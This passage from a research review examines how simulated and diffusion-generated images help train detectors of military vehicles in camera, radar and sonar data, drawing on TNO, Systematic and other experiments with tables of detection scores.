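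The test photographs limit how far these results apply to military use. The group collected both the training and test photographs from the web, so the two sets probably share similar framing, distance and lighting. Web pictures of military vehicles are mostly close-ups, often taken from the front. Training on real images therefore taught the detectors the style of the test images as well as the appearance of the vehicles. A drone's detector would have to learn from whatever pictures exist, perhaps from parades, and then recognize small vehicles from above, so the gain from two photographs could be much smaller.

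### Simulated and real images stay apart inside the network

In their companion paper, Heslinga and colleagues at TNO examined how the network represented real and simulated images, using the Mask R-CNN that had trained on simulated images and 24 photographs per type. They used t-SNE, which places images with similar features close together on a flat map. The map included all 449 real test photographs and equal numbers of images from the varied and the less varied simulated sets.

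The real and simulated images fell into clearly separate areas of the map, although this detector scored 0.762 on real photographs. Feature alignment is based on the idea that transfer works when the two kinds of image have similar features, but this network worked well without that similarity. It had labelled examples of every type from both sources, so it could learn one set of cues for simulated images and another for real ones.

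A t-SNE map is weak evidence of how the network works, because t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups and the map does not show whether the separation comes from the vehicles or their surroundings. The separation is consistent with the scores, however. If the network processes photographs mostly with cues learned from photographs, simulated images should add little once there are enough photographs, and with 24 photographs per type they added only 0.040 to the score.

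### When simulated images stop helping

*Generating Synthetic Image Data with Blender to Address Data Scarcity* (2026), by Berndt, Christensen and Jochumsen of the Danish military software company Systematic, reports a case in which simulated images made a detector worse. They had 420 labelled photographs of military vehicles and rendered another 420 images from ten 3D models, with random turret positions, camera angles, lighting and terrain. A program tilted each vehicle to match the slope under it and rejected slopes steeper than 30 degrees. They trained pairs of detectors, one on photographs alone and one on the same photographs plus all 420 simulated images, and repeated this with smaller and smaller shares of the photographs. They tested every detector on 320 other photographs.

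The table gives precision, recall and the F-score, which combines the two, in rounded percentages.

| Real training images | Precision, real only | Precision, with simulated | Recall, real only | Recall, with simulated | F-score, real only | F-score, with simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 88 | 91 | 20 | 41 | 32 | 57 |
| 42 | 81 | 86 | 23 | 38 | 35 | 53 |
| 105 | 95 | 88 | 55 | 74 | 70 | 80 |
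| 210 | 98 | 96 | 47 | 53 | 64 | 69 |
| 420 | 93 | 97 | 64 | 48 | 76 | 65 |

Adding simulated images to 21 photographs doubled the share of vehicles that the detector found, without lowering precision. Berndt, writing for his employer in *Teaching AI to Spot Vehicles When Real Data Is Scarce*, calls the low end of the range "close to a free lunch". With all 420 photographs, adding simulated images cut false alarms from 49 to 15, but it also cut the number of vehicles found from 688 to 521, out of 1,079 in the test images. That is a bad trade for anyone searching for vehicles. Berndt and colleagues suggest that the simulated images made the detector too strict about what a vehicle looks like, so it rejected the harder cases.

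The general pattern agrees with the TNO results and with learning theory, which predicts that above some number of real images the best weight for simulated ones is zero. The exact turning point in this experiment is doubtful because Berndt's group reports one run for each condition, and its figures vary in ways that the amount of data can't explain. Without simulated images, recall fell from 55% to 47% when the number of photographs doubled from 105 to 210. With simulated images, recall was 74% with 105 photographs and only 48% with 420. The detector with the highest F-score in the experiment was trained on the simulated images and a quarter of the photographs.

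Part of the swing in precision and recall may come from differences in the detectors' confidence scores. Both measures depend on the confidence threshold above which the evaluator counts an alert. If one detector gives slightly lower confidence to everything, it will have higher precision and lower recall at that threshold, even if it ranks vehicles above background just as well as the other. Average confidence fell slightly when the group added simulated images to all 420 photographs. The mAP, which covers every confidence level, would show whether the detector had become worse or was only giving lower confidence scores, but the paper does not report it.

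The training schedule may also have played a part. Berndt's group trained every detector on 25,000 random draws from its image pool, so that none would have the advantage of longer training. Each photograph came up about 60 times when the pool held only the 420 photographs, but about 30 times when it also held 420 simulated images, so the simulated images took the place of real ones. TNO's mixed runs replaced half of the real images in the same way and still improved, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation.

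In a later TNO experiment, Fokkinga and colleagues trained RF-DETR, the same detector and size that Berndt's group used, on 360 photographs. Adding 2,250 simulated images raised mAP from 0.831 to 0.879, averaged over three runs. Berndt's group had a similar number of photographs but lost accuracy when it added simulated images. TNO's photographs covered 15 vehicle types, with only 24 for each, while Berndt's classes were broader, such as military trucks and main battle tanks. The number of real images per type and the similarity between types probably both matter more than the total number of real images.

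When thousands of real images are available, simulated ones may add nothing, even if they do no harm. *UnrealEvent* (2026) studied traffic detection with event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of full pictures. A detector trained on images from Unreal Engine scored an average precision of 0.074 for vehicles on real recordings, and fine-tuning on 2,436 real images raised this to 0.606. However, a second detector trained from scratch on the same real images did as well or slightly better. Without this control, the researchers could easily have credited the simulated images with an improvement that came from the real ones. Kiefer and colleagues recommended simulated images as a first stage of training for drone detectors, and a developer who follows that advice should run the same control.

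Other groups report that mixing simulated and real images also helps with images other than ordinary photographs. Heslinga and colleagues' review of military work lists a thermal experiment on vehicles and people by Spell and colleagues (2024) and a target-recognition experiment by de Melo and colleagues (2023). In both, training on real and simulated images together worked better than training on real images alone. Researchers are less likely to publish mixtures that failed, so the list probably overstates how often mixing helps.

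### Adding images from diffusion models

Simulation needs 3D models, which are hard to get for foreign vehicles, so Fokkinga and colleagues tested whether images from a diffusion model could be used instead. They trained detectors on images from their adapted FLUX.1 models, generated with and without guidance from outlines of 3D models, and tested them on the same 449 web photographs as before. The scores are mAP at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, averaged over three runs.

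| Training images | 8 photographs per type | 24 photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 0.629 | 0.831 |
| Generated images only | 0.488 | 0.577 |
| Photographs and generated images | 0.709 | 0.859 |
| Photographs and outline-guided generated images | 0.760 | 0.882 |
| Photographs and simulated images | 0.778 | 0.879 |
| Photographs, simulated and generated images | 0.791 | 0.884 |
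| Photographs, simulated and outline-guided generated images | 0.827 | 0.893 |

A detector trained only on simulated images scored 0.266, compared with 0.488 for one trained only on images from the diffusion model. The comparison is unfair to simulation, because the diffusion model had learned from eight photographs per type. Training a detector directly on those photographs gave 0.629, so the generated images had lost some of what the photographs contained. They helped only when the detector also trained on the photographs, perhaps by adding a wider range of surroundings and lighting.

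Adding generated images to the photographs brought about half the gain of adding simulated ones (0.080 against 0.149 with eight photographs per type). Generated images are a reasonable choice for a developer who has photographs but no 3D model. A developer who already has a simulator gains very little from adding plain generated images (about 0.013 with eight photographs per type), but more from adding outline-guided ones (about 0.049).

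With 24 photographs per type, controlling the viewpoint of the generated images made little difference. Fokkinga's group suggests that this has more to do with the test than with the method. The diffusion model mostly produces frontal close-ups, which match the web photographs in the test, while images with a wider range of viewpoints prepare a detector for views that the test rarely includes. The two kinds of generated image could rank quite differently on drone footage.

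The group also sees signs of saturation, since every combination with 24 photographs scores between 0.859 and 0.893. It can't tell whether the detectors are close to the best possible score on this test or whether the synthetic images no longer add new information. Most of the gains came from naming vehicles correctly, because finding a large vehicle in a close-up is easy. The results therefore give little evidence of how well the detectors find small or partly hidden vehicles in a wide scene.

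Besides the eight photographs per type used for training, the group used 150 validation photographs, ten per type, to choose the best detector from different stages of training. A developer with only eight photographs of each vehicle would have to take the validation images out of those eight or do without validation. The French radar group prefers to keep scarce real images for tuning and validation rather than train on them.

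### Overhead imagery and unlabelled real images

In images from drones, aircraft and satellites, people and vehicles cover few pixels and appear from above, a difficulty that web photographs do not have. In *Exploring the Impact of Synthetic Data for Aerial-view Human Detection*, a paper with co-authors at the US Army's research laboratory, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the difference between synthetic and real images the biggest obstacle to training on synthetic data for this task. They note that the usual remedy is to make the synthetic images look more real before training.

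Overhead detectors also lose accuracy when they move from one real region to another. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains* (2025) uses diffusion models to produce training images that resemble a new region, and introduces test data from New Zealand and Utah. In average precision, the resulting detectors beat detectors trained only on the original region by 4 to 23%, and other methods that adapt to unlabelled images by 7 to 40%. The low ends of these ranges are small enough that a developer could not count on a large gain. The work suggests that generated images could help even when no vehicle types are missing, for example when a force has plenty of vehicle images from its own training grounds but none from the place where it is going.

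Hofmeijer and colleagues cite an experiment by Snel and colleagues in which inpainting vehicles of the rarer classes into drone images also improved detection.

Unlabelled real footage is much easier to get than labelled footage, and domain adaptation uses it to adjust the network or the simulated images. *Exploring Syn-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Military Target Detection* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2025) applies this to detectors that train on Unreal Engine scenes and must then find military targets in real photographs. A force with hours of unlabelled drone video would be in a similar position. The theoretical warning about feature alignment applies here too, so even a small set of labelled real images is valuable for checking the adapted detector.

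Another approach leaves the trained detector unchanged and alters the real images it receives. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a method in which a diffusion model, trained on the same images as the detector, redraws each new image to resemble those training images. Later researchers objected that the redrawn images still differ from the training images, and proposed retraining the detector on images that have gone through a similar process. The approach needs no real images in training, which would suit a force that has none. It is risky for telling vehicle types apart, because the diffusion model may change the details that distinguish one tank from another.

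Camus's group found that GANs that refine simulated radar images fail on vehicle types missing from their real training images, probably because the errors in a simulated image depend on the vehicle's shape. For example, a GAN may learn that the simulator draws one howitzer's gun mount too brightly, but this does not help it correct the simulated image of another vehicle.

### Simulated objects in real surroundings

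Developers can also combine simulated and real data within one image by placing a simulated object in real sensor data. Camus's group trained radar detectors on simulated vehicles in real scenes, and TNO used the same approach with sonar to recognise unexploded munitions on and under the seabed of harbours. TNO's researchers used an exact physical simulation of two dummy munitions, both aluminium cylinders, to compute more than 1,000 echoes with different angles, burial depths and kinds of sediment. They inserted these echoes into data from their own sonar and added several hundred real echoes from stones and other clutter. They then tested how well the classifier separated 87 real images of the dummies from 153 real images of clutter.

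The result depended on the form of the data given to the classifier. With sonar images, it did almost as well on the real dummies as on simulated ones, but with charts of how strongly the object echoes at each frequency and angle, it did much worse on the real dummies. Both forms came from the same simulated echoes. Heslinga and colleagues connect the difference to noise, which affects the images less than the charts. A developer can thus reduce the sim-to-real gap without changing the simulator, by choosing a form of data in which the simulator's errors matter less. This choice may give up useful information, however, because the charts contain clues about what an object is made of. The test was also easy for the simulation, because TNO knew the exact size and material of both cylinders.

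### Why a few real images help so much

Researchers agree that a few real images improve a detector trained on simulated images far more than one would expect from so few. Hofmeijer and colleagues call the reason an important open question. The proposed explanations lead to different predictions, some of which matter a great deal to a force that lacks real images of a particular vehicle.

Adding a few real photographs to the training set may stop a network from relying on artefacts in the simulated images that happen to predict the vehicle type. The photographs lack these artefacts, so the network has to use other features. If the artefacts come from the renderer in general, photographs of any vehicle should help, including a force's own tanks, but if they come from the 3D model of one vehicle, only photographs of that vehicle can correct the problem.

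Ljungqvist and colleagues, cited by Hofmeijer and colleagues, compared detectors trained on real and on synthetic images and found that they differ mainly in the later layers. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine these into objects. A few photographs may be enough to change how the network combines these cues, while learning the cues from scratch would take many more. If so, developers could keep the early layers fixed, retrain only the later ones on a few real images, and recover most of the lost performance. *UnrealEvent* did this and recovered a great deal of it. However, training from scratch on the same images worked slightly better, so the experiment does not show that the early layers had learned anything especially useful from simulation.

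The simulated vehicles may also have errors, such as a missing fuel drum or a turret of the wrong shape, and photographs supply the correct details. If so, the gain should be limited to the vehicle types in the photographs, depend heavily on which photographs the developer has, and shrink as the 3D models improve. TNO's results varied across three runs with different pairs of photographs, which fits the second prediction, though any very small sample would produce similar variation.

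The real training and test images both came from the web, so part of the gain may come from the detector learning the style of web photographs. If so, a detector trained with a few web photographs would gain much less when tested on drone video. Testing a detector trained on the same mixture with images from a different sensor would show how much of the gain this explains.

A direct test could separate most of these explanations. A developer would train a detector on simulated images of all 15 types and real photographs of only 14, measure how well it recognises the one left out, and repeat this for each type. If the score for the missing type rises nearly as much as the others, the photographs correct something general about simulation; otherwise, the detector is learning about individual vehicles from them. Heslinga's and Fokkinga's groups both used the same number of photographs for every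 type, so their results can't answer the question. GAN refinement failed on unseen radar targets, which hints that photographs may not help with missing types either, although that was a different method and a different sensor.

### Equipment that nobody has photographed

In these experiments, every gain from combining simulated and real images required real images of the vehicles that the detector had to recognise. For a vehicle that nobody has photographed, the relevant TNO score is the one for training without photographs, which was 0.338 or less. Diffusion models have the same problem because they also have to learn each vehicle type from photographs.

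The largest gain came from adding two real pictures per vehicle type, which intelligence services will often have for a new vehicle, perhaps from a parade or a satellite. But pictures from one parade are likely to show the same clean vehicle in the same light and from similar angles, whereas TNO's pictures came from many sources. None of these studies tested two near-identical pictures, and the variation in results between different pairs suggests that they could work poorly.

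A force can record the ground, sensor noise and local civilian traffic in advance, then insert simulated targets into the recordings. TNO tested a version of this idea for long-range sonar, where the water distorts echoes differently from place to place. Classifiers trained without data for the place where they would work did worst in every comparison, but improved after fine-tuning on targets simulated for that place. The experiment shows that matching the surroundings helps, but because both the targets and the sea were simulated, it does not show how well this would work with a real sonar.

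## Experiments that change one part of the simulation at a time

A transfer test measures only the total loss in performance, and comparing published scores does little to explain it. In radar, as Camus and colleagues point out, every group has its own simulator, 3D models, materials, learning algorithm and test images, so two results can differ for several reasons at once. A few groups have therefore run controlled experiments, in which they make training sets that differ in one property, train the same kind of model on each, and test all the models on the same images. The difference in score measures the effect of that property, at least when combined with the fixed settings.

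### Cutting the variation in rendered images

The main experiment of this kind with camera images comes from TNO. In *The effect of simulation variety on a deep learning-based military vehicle detector*, Eker, Heslinga and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on simulated images alone to find four vehicles that are easy to tell apart: the Fennek scout car, the Boxer armoured personnel carrier, the Panzerhaubitze 2000 howitzer and a DAF military truck. They first rendered a varied training set in Blender, then reduced one property at a time, each time rendering the images again and training a new detector. The table shows the reductions that Heslinga and colleagues report.

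| Property | Varied set | Reduced set |
|---|---|---|
| Images per vehicle type | 800 | 100 |
| Background panoramas | 100 | 4 |
| Textures per vehicle | 3 or 4 | 1 |
| Subtypes per vehicle | Up to 7 | 1 |
| Vehicle configuration | Half standard, half random | Standard only |
| Forward and sideways tilt | Varied | None |
| Horizontal viewing angles | Full circle | 4 |
| Distances from the camera | 10 to 100 metres | 3 fixed distances |

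The varied set gave an mAP of 0.76 on real photographs, and every reduction in variety lowered the score. The group repeated each experiment three times with newly rendered images, and the results differed little between repeats except when the group used a single subtype per vehicle. Those scores varied widely, probably because some of the 3D models were better than others.

These results show that developers should not neglect any of the properties, but they are a poor guide to which deserves the most work, because the reductions differ greatly in size. Going from 100 backgrounds to 4 removes 96% of them, while going from three textures to one removes two thirds. A loss from reducing a property also doesn't show that increasing it would help, and Heslinga and colleagues expect the benefit of each property to level off at some point.

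With the varied set, the detector scored 0.95 at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, so it found and named nearly all the vehicles. The 0.76 is lower mainly because the strict form of mAP also depends on how tightly the boxes fit. Some of the reductions may have made the boxes looser without causing the detector to confuse one vehicle with another.

TNO's less varied set for its 15 vehicle types cut the variation in nearly all of these properties at once, but kept the subtypes because of the swings in the earlier experiment. Heslinga and colleagues report that detectors trained on this set alone scored 0.192 (Mask R-CNN) and 0.233 (Grounding DINO) on real photographs, against about 0.34 for both with the varied set. The extra variation helped a great deal but was still far from enough. Adding two photographs per type raised Mask R-CNN's score by 0.221, more than the 0.146 gained from all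 the extra variation. The group suspects that higher fidelity could supply the missing details.

Two civilian experiments give separate figures or rankings for each property. *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018) describes a car detector that learned from simulated scenes with random lights and textures. Its developers tested it on KITTI, a public set of real street photographs, where it reached an average precision of 73.7%. Leaving out one random element at a time gave these scores:

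| Training images | Average precision on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 73.7% |
| No random changes of brightness and contrast | 73.6% |
| 4,000 textures instead of 8,000 | 71.5% |
| No random textures on the cars | 69.0% |
| Fixed lighting | 67.6% |

Lighting mattered most here. Once the lights in the scene were random, changing the brightness and contrast of the finished images added almost nothing, which suggests that the two have much the same effect. The number of textures still made a difference at several thousand, far beyond the three or four per vehicle in the TNO set.

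The other experiment, in *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (2019), used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Deer were rare in the real training set, so the researchers added 100,000 simulated ones, varying the animal's pose, the lighting and the 3D model of the deer. Varying all three together worked best on cameras at new locations, but the largest gain came from simulating night images as well as daytime ones. Night images made up 49% of the real training set and 56% of the test images from new locations, so adding only daytime deer taught the classifier to expect deer by day. The gain came from a more realistic proportion of night images, which a developer can set only with some knowledge of the conditions of use.

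Changing the simulated camera can also do harm. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) compared simulated cameras for a robot that had to detect traffic cones, changing one component at a time. A detector trained on images with simulated white balance, a colour correction common in digital cameras, had a much larger gap between its scores on real images and on its own simulated images than one trained with the baseline camera. An added step in the sensor model may not make the images more useful, so it is worth testing.

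### Swapping the radar simulator

In October 2025 Camus and colleagues published what they believe to be the first comparison of two radar simulators with everything else equal. MOCEM searches a 3D model for standard reflecting shapes, while Salsa traces rays. They gave both simulators the same 3D models from the internet and the same materials. They trained recognition models on each set of images with ADASCA and tested them on the 3,203 real MSTAR test images.

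| Simulator | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM | 80.58% |
| Salsa | 86.35% |
| Both | 87.91% |

Models trained on Salsa images classified about 185 more test images correctly than models trained on MOCEM images, a gap of nearly six percentage points. That is large for two programs that use the same physical approximations and the same fast way of forming an image.

The result does not show which difference between the programs caused the gap. The programs follow different numbers of bounces and treat rough surfaces differently, and only MOCEM discards reflections that don't fit a standard shape. To keep the comparison fair, Camus and colleagues also left out random changes to individual reflecting elements, which only MOCEM allows. They plan to measure the effect of these changes separately.

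The MOCEM score was about four points higher than in the group's earlier work, a gain almost as large as the one from switching simulators. The group attributes the rise to a small change in ADASCA, which now works on a finer grid than the final image. An echo can therefore lie between the centres of two pixels, as it does in a real radar image.

Combining the simulators added another 1.6 points, or about 50 images. The group had expected the simulators' errors to balance each other, and considers the gain significant because Salsa alone left only 14 points of possible improvement. Balanced errors are a plausible explanation, but the combined training set also contained two versions of every view instead of one. A fair control would have been to train on two different sets of Salsa images.

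Most of the remaining errors involve the two tanks. The combined model recognised 99% of the D7 bulldozers and about 90% or more of five other types, but only 81.7% of the T-62s and 76.1% of the T-72s. It mistook 20.4% of the T-72 images for T-62s, which accounts for about 85% of its errors on the T-72. The group's 2022 model had recognised 77% of the T-72s. By 2025 overall accuracy had risen by more than 12 points, but accuracy on the T-72 had not improved. The tanks are similar, but another likely factor is that both simulators started from the same 3D models. If a turret had the wrong shape, the error would appear in both sets of images, and swapping or combining the simulators could not correct it.

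Camus and colleagues also mention a single-blind trial on real radar images of other vehicles, taken with another radar at other viewing angles. The team that simulated the images and trained the models never saw the test data, and the results were "similar". The trial matters because the group has made design choices for years while watching its scores on MSTAR, and this is its only reported evidence of transfer to another radar. But the paper doesn't give the accuracy, the number of vehicle types or a description of the terrain, and the test data are not public, so outsiders can give the trial only a little weight until the group publishes the figures.

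### The ground under the vehicle

Coupling is the part of the radar echo that bounces between the vehicle and the ground. In August 2026 Camus and colleagues measured how much the simulation of coupling affects accuracy on real images. They used Salsa to make eleven sets of training images with the same vehicles and viewing angles. One set had no coupling, one had a perfectly flat ground, and nine had randomly generated rough grounds. Each rough ground is described by the typical height of its bumps (the standard deviation of the surface height) and its correlation length, which is roughly how wide the bumps are. The group trained three models on each flat-ground or rough-ground set and averaged their accuracy on the real MSTAR images.

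| Simulated ground | Bump height | Correlation length | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coupling | – | – | 77.93% |
| Flat | 0 | – | 79.43% |
| Smooth, such as tarmac | 0.4 cm | 12 cm | 84.47% |
| Short grass | 0.8 cm | 12 cm | 85.45% |
| Moderately rough bare soil | 1.2 cm | 12 cm | 86.42% |
| Gently undulating | 1 cm | 30 cm | 82.34% |
| Rolling | 2 cm | 30 cm | 83.36% |
| Moderately rugged | 3 cm | 30 cm | 85.08% |
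| Strongly undulating | 4.5 cm | 30 cm | 85.58% |
| Highly rugged | 6 cm | 30 cm | 85.53% |
| Extremely rough | 8 cm | 30 cm | 85.93% |

Ignoring coupling lowered the score by 8.5 points compared with the best ground. The smaller loss given in the paper's abstract, more than 4%, is the difference between the best and worst of the rough grounds. A flat ground, whose echo is too regular, scored only 1.5 points higher than no coupling. Bumps of just four millimetres recovered five of the seven points between the flat ground and the best one.

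Camus and colleagues conclude that the simulated roughness should match that of the real ground, but their table only weakly supports this. They inferred the best match from the accuracy scores, without measuring the MSTAR field, and the ground with eight-centimetre bumps, which they call extreme, scored within half a point of the best. Accuracy generally rose with bump height for both correlation lengths, so the simulated ground may only need to be rough enough to break up the mirror-like echo. Differences of half a point between averages of three models could also be chance. Soil moisture, which changes how strongly the ground reflects radar waves, made only a minor difference.

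How each simulator models the ground may also explain part of the gap between the two, though nobody has tested this directly. The 2025 comparison used a rough ground in Salsa, whereas MOCEM approximates roughness with formulas, and MOCEM's 80.58% is close to Salsa's score with a flat ground.

In the same study the group varied the density of Salsa's rays, which is a test of how much precision a simulation needs:

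| One ray per | Time for 21,600 images | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square millimetre | About 7 hours | Almost as high as the best |
| 1 square centimetre | About 7 minutes | 85% |
| 10 square centimetres | About 1 minute | 81.5% |
| 100 square centimetres | About 1 minute | 79.5% |
| 1,000 square centimetres | About 1 minute | 41.55% |

The finest simulation took sixty times as long as the one with one ray per square centimetre and did not produce better models. Using a hundred times fewer rays than one per square centimetre reduced accuracy about as much as making the ground flat. The difference between one ray per square millimetre and one per ten square centimetres is barely visible in the images, so a developer who checked them by eye might have worked on the wrong part of the simulation.

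A force usually won't know what ground an enemy vehicle will stand on, so the group trained new models on images from all nine rough grounds in its set of 648,000 images. For each training image, the program picked one of the grounds at random. Single models reached 86.5% on average, and averaging the predictions of five models raised this to 87%. The 86.5% is no better than the result from the best single ground, but it is 1.6 points above the average of the nine and about 4 above the worst. Training on all nine removed the need to choose a ground, with almost no loss of accuracy. The result is also close to the 87.91% from combining two simulators, so the gain in that experiment may have come more from variety in general than from MOCEM in particular.

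MSTAR can't be used to test these models on other ground because, as far as Camus and colleagues know, all its vehicles stood on the same field. They therefore simulated a test set with the same viewing angles as the real one and nine new rough grounds, generated from the same nine pairs of numbers as the training grounds. They also altered the test images to mislead the models slightly, as a stand-in for the sim-to-real gap. Models trained on a single ground scored 93.0% on new ground of the same roughness and almost 4 points less on ground of a different roughness. Models trained on all nine grounds averaged 93.6% and scored 91.7% on the worst one.

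This experiment isolates the effect of the ground well, but the models trained on every roughness were never tested on an unfamiliar one. Training on eight grounds and testing on the ninth would have been closer to the problem a military force faces. The 3D models were the same in training and testing, and the grounds were all random bumpy surfaces without ditches, vegetation or rubble. The group plans to add trees and bushes, turn the turrets, and add and remove parts such as fuel tanks. Changes to turrets and parts may matter more than the ground, since even the models that Camus and colleagues trained on real MSTAR images lost 12 to 21 points on other vehicles of the same type.

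### Changing only the sea

Long-range sonar is similarly affected by its surroundings. The speed of sound in water changes with temperature and depth, which bends the sound's path, and in shallow water the sound also bounces between the surface and the seabed. The same object can therefore return very different echoes in summer and winter.

Heslinga and colleagues describe a TNO sonar experiment that kept the objects the same and varied the marine environment. The researchers simulated four environments: shallow water with a constant speed of sound, shallow water in winter, shallow water in summer, and deep water. In each, they placed hollow steel spheres at random depths as targets and solid granite spheres on the seabed as clutter, all between 2 and 15 kilometres from the sonar. They simulated twelve sonar pulses per environment, six with 100 steel spheres each and six with 100 granite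 spheres each. They then trained three kinds of classifier to distinguish the echoes of steel from those of granite. The most successful was a convolutional network, the usual type for images.

The researchers trained each classifier in three ways:

- only on environments other than the one in the test
- only on the environment in the test
- on the other environments, followed by fine-tuning on a small amount of data from the one in the test

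Training without the test environment gave the worst result for every type of classifier. The same happened when the seabed type or water depth varied instead. Fine-tuning did slightly better than training on the test environment alone, probably because the fine-tuned classifiers had seen more data.

The training and test echoes came from the same simulator, so the whole loss came from the change in conditions. A developer with a perfect simulator would face the same loss after simulating the wrong sea, and any errors in the simulator would add to it. The size of the loss may not carry over to real targets, however, because all the steel spheres floated in the water and all the granite ones lay on the bottom. A classifier could therefore have learned to recognise an object's depth from the way its echo travelled, and that cue would change from one sea to another more than the sphere's material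 does.

Heslinga and colleagues also found that adding more environments to the training set helped some of the classifiers, even when the added environments differed from the test environment. Varied training data can therefore partly make up for not knowing the conditions where a classifier will be used. But a navy can often measure the speed of sound where it operates, simulate targets in that water and fine-tune its classifier.

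### Variation or realism

Researchers disagree about whether a developer with limited time should make simulated images more varied or more realistic. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that several studies found increasing variation more effective than increasing visual realism, although much work with generative models aims at realism. The studies they cite concern industrial objects and cars in street photographs.

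*Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* describes a car detector trained on scenes with random textures and lights that looked nothing like real streets. On the KITTI photographs, it did about as well as a detector trained on Virtual KITTI, a set of game-engine images that copy scenes from KITTI.

Pasios compared image translation models, and his results favour making images realistic by matching the colours and general character of a real dataset rather than by rebuilding shapes and materials. But he trained no detector on the images, so the comparison doesn't show whether developers should make them look real at all.

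The radar experiments are better evidence for realism, because Camus's group measured accuracy on real images. Accuracy rose by up to 8.5 points when the group simulated a physical effect that a simpler program would leave out. This gain came from reproducing the radar measurement more faithfully and had little to do with how convincing the images look to a person. The group also improved accuracy by varying the radar's resolution, noise and background far beyond what MSTAR contains.

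Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences between the tasks. A car differs from a road, a wall or a tree in its overall shape. Almost any 3D model of a car has that shape, and random textures and lights force the detector to rely on it. A T-62 differs from a T-72 in the turret, the spacing of the wheels and a few fittings. If the 3D models have these details wrong, varying the lighting will not correct them, and randomising the fittings could remove the cues that separate the tanks. This would explain why TNO's varied simulation was good enough for four distinct vehicles but not for 15, and why accuracy on the T-72 was no higher in 2025 than in 2022, although overall accuracy had risen.

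On this reading, developers need fidelity in the features that distinguish one type from another, and variation in nearly everything else. This fits the theory of domain randomization, in which the developer has to separate relevant properties from irrelevant ones, but the evidence is still indirect. A direct test would train on four datasets, combining detailed or crude 3D models with wide or narrow variation, and test on real images of similar vehicles. At TNO, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024) studied part of this by examining how the quality of the 3D models affects a detector for similar vehicles.

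It would also help to measure a simulation's fidelity without training a new model each time. Heslinga and colleagues tried this in military operations planning. They compared the movements of simulated soldiers with those recorded during a 20-hour Dutch exercise in a training village, and trained a simple program on each version of the simulation to predict how long a mission would take. Simulations whose soldiers moved more like the real ones tended to produce better predictions, but the correlation was fairly low, and the data came from one exercise. Developers of synthetic images don't yet have a measure that reliably predicts how well a detector will perform.

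### What these experiments can say about unseen terrain

None of the military experiments tested a model on real images from terrain that its developers had deliberately left out of training. The web photographs in TNO's tests show vehicles in many places, but the researchers did not sort them by terrain, so a detector could do well on average and still fail in snow. Cutting the background panoramas from 100 to 4 lowered the score, which suggests that a detector needs many kinds of surroundings. That result does not show how the detector would do in surroundings unlike any of the 100. The radar and sonar experiments varied conditions only inside the simulation.

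The wildlife study comes closest to a real test because it used images from cameras at new locations, and adding simulated deer to the training images still helped. But those models had also trained on real photographs from other locations, which a force without images of an enemy vehicle could not do.

Radar researchers could now run the missing experiment without any captured armoured vehicles. The Chinese ATRNet-STAR set contains real radar images of civilian vehicles in five kinds of scene, and some of the vehicles appear in more than one. A group with a fast simulator could model those vehicles on a city street, train a classifier on the simulated images, and test it on the real images from woodland and bare soil. Comparing the result with that of a classifier trained on real city images and tested the same way would separate the loss of accuracy caused by simulation from the loss caused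 by the new terrain.

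## Studies of the errors that synthetic training hides or creates

An average score does not show which vehicles a model gets wrong, or why. Operators need to know whether its usual mistake is missing a tank, reporting a T-72 as a T-62, or reporting a tractor as a howitzer, because the consequences are very different. Synthetic images cause some errors, for example when one vehicle has a better 3D model than another. A model can also learn biases from real images. Other errors stay hidden until someone uses the model, because neither the training images nor the test images contain the objects that cause them.

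### Uneven 3D models

Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024) report in *Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data* that TNO's detector for 15 military vehicle types, trained only on simulated images, classified some types correctly up to 85% of the time and never identified others. They found a strong correlation between the accuracy for a type and the number of polygons (flat facets) in its 3D model, which was 625 for the M109 howitzer and 12,261 for the T-90 tank. The detector also predicted the T-90, Fennek, Boxer, and Scania and DAF trucks too often, and four of these five vehicles had detailed 3D models.

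To see whether uneven detail caused the bias, the group simplified the 3D models to about 1,000 polygons each. A program cut off thin parts such as antennas and small mirrors, rebuilt each shape from small cubes, and merged facets that lay at nearly the same angle. The heavy version used cubes twice as wide as those in the light version and turned the T-90's smoke grenade launchers into a plain block. Two further versions simplified only the models with more than 1,000 polygons. The group rendered 6,000 images for each version and trained each detector six times. The scores are strict mAP.

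| 3D models | Grounding DINO | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.351 | 0.349 |
| All simplified, light | 0.308 | 0.318 |
| Only detailed models simplified, light | 0.322 | 0.313 |
| All simplified, heavy | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| Only detailed models simplified, heavy | 0.310 | 0.286 |

Every simplification lowered the average score, but the errors became more evenly spread across the types. Grounding DINO's scores varied by up to 0.03 between runs, so its smaller drops could be partly due to chance. Mask R-CNN's scores varied much less, and its accuracy also fell.

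In the light version in which only the detailed models changed, Grounding DINO recognised the crudely modelled vehicles more often. This is the most informative result because it shows that part of the detector's earlier failure on those vehicles came from preferring the names of better-modelled ones. A developer who improves the 3D model of one vehicle may therefore make the detector worse at recognising other vehicles.

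Eker and colleagues conclude that developers should add detail to the crude models instead of removing it from the good ones. They also warn that polygon count may not be the decisive factor, since texture quality or shape accuracy could matter more. Some vehicles may also be easier to recognise than others. An army probably has better 3D models of its own vehicles than of an opponent's, so a detector trained on both could be biased towards reporting friendly vehicles, but this is an inference that the experiment did not test.

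Radar simulation has the same weakness. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) traces the differences between simulated and measured radar images to inaccurate 3D models, approximated reflections and background clutter. Clutter errors affect all vehicle types similarly, while a faulty 3D model affects one type and those that resemble it. Polygon count is unlikely to help predict which 3D models will cause misclassification, because the faults Camus's group listed in its 3D models did not predict which vehicles its networks would misclassify.

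### Traces of the renderer and the generator

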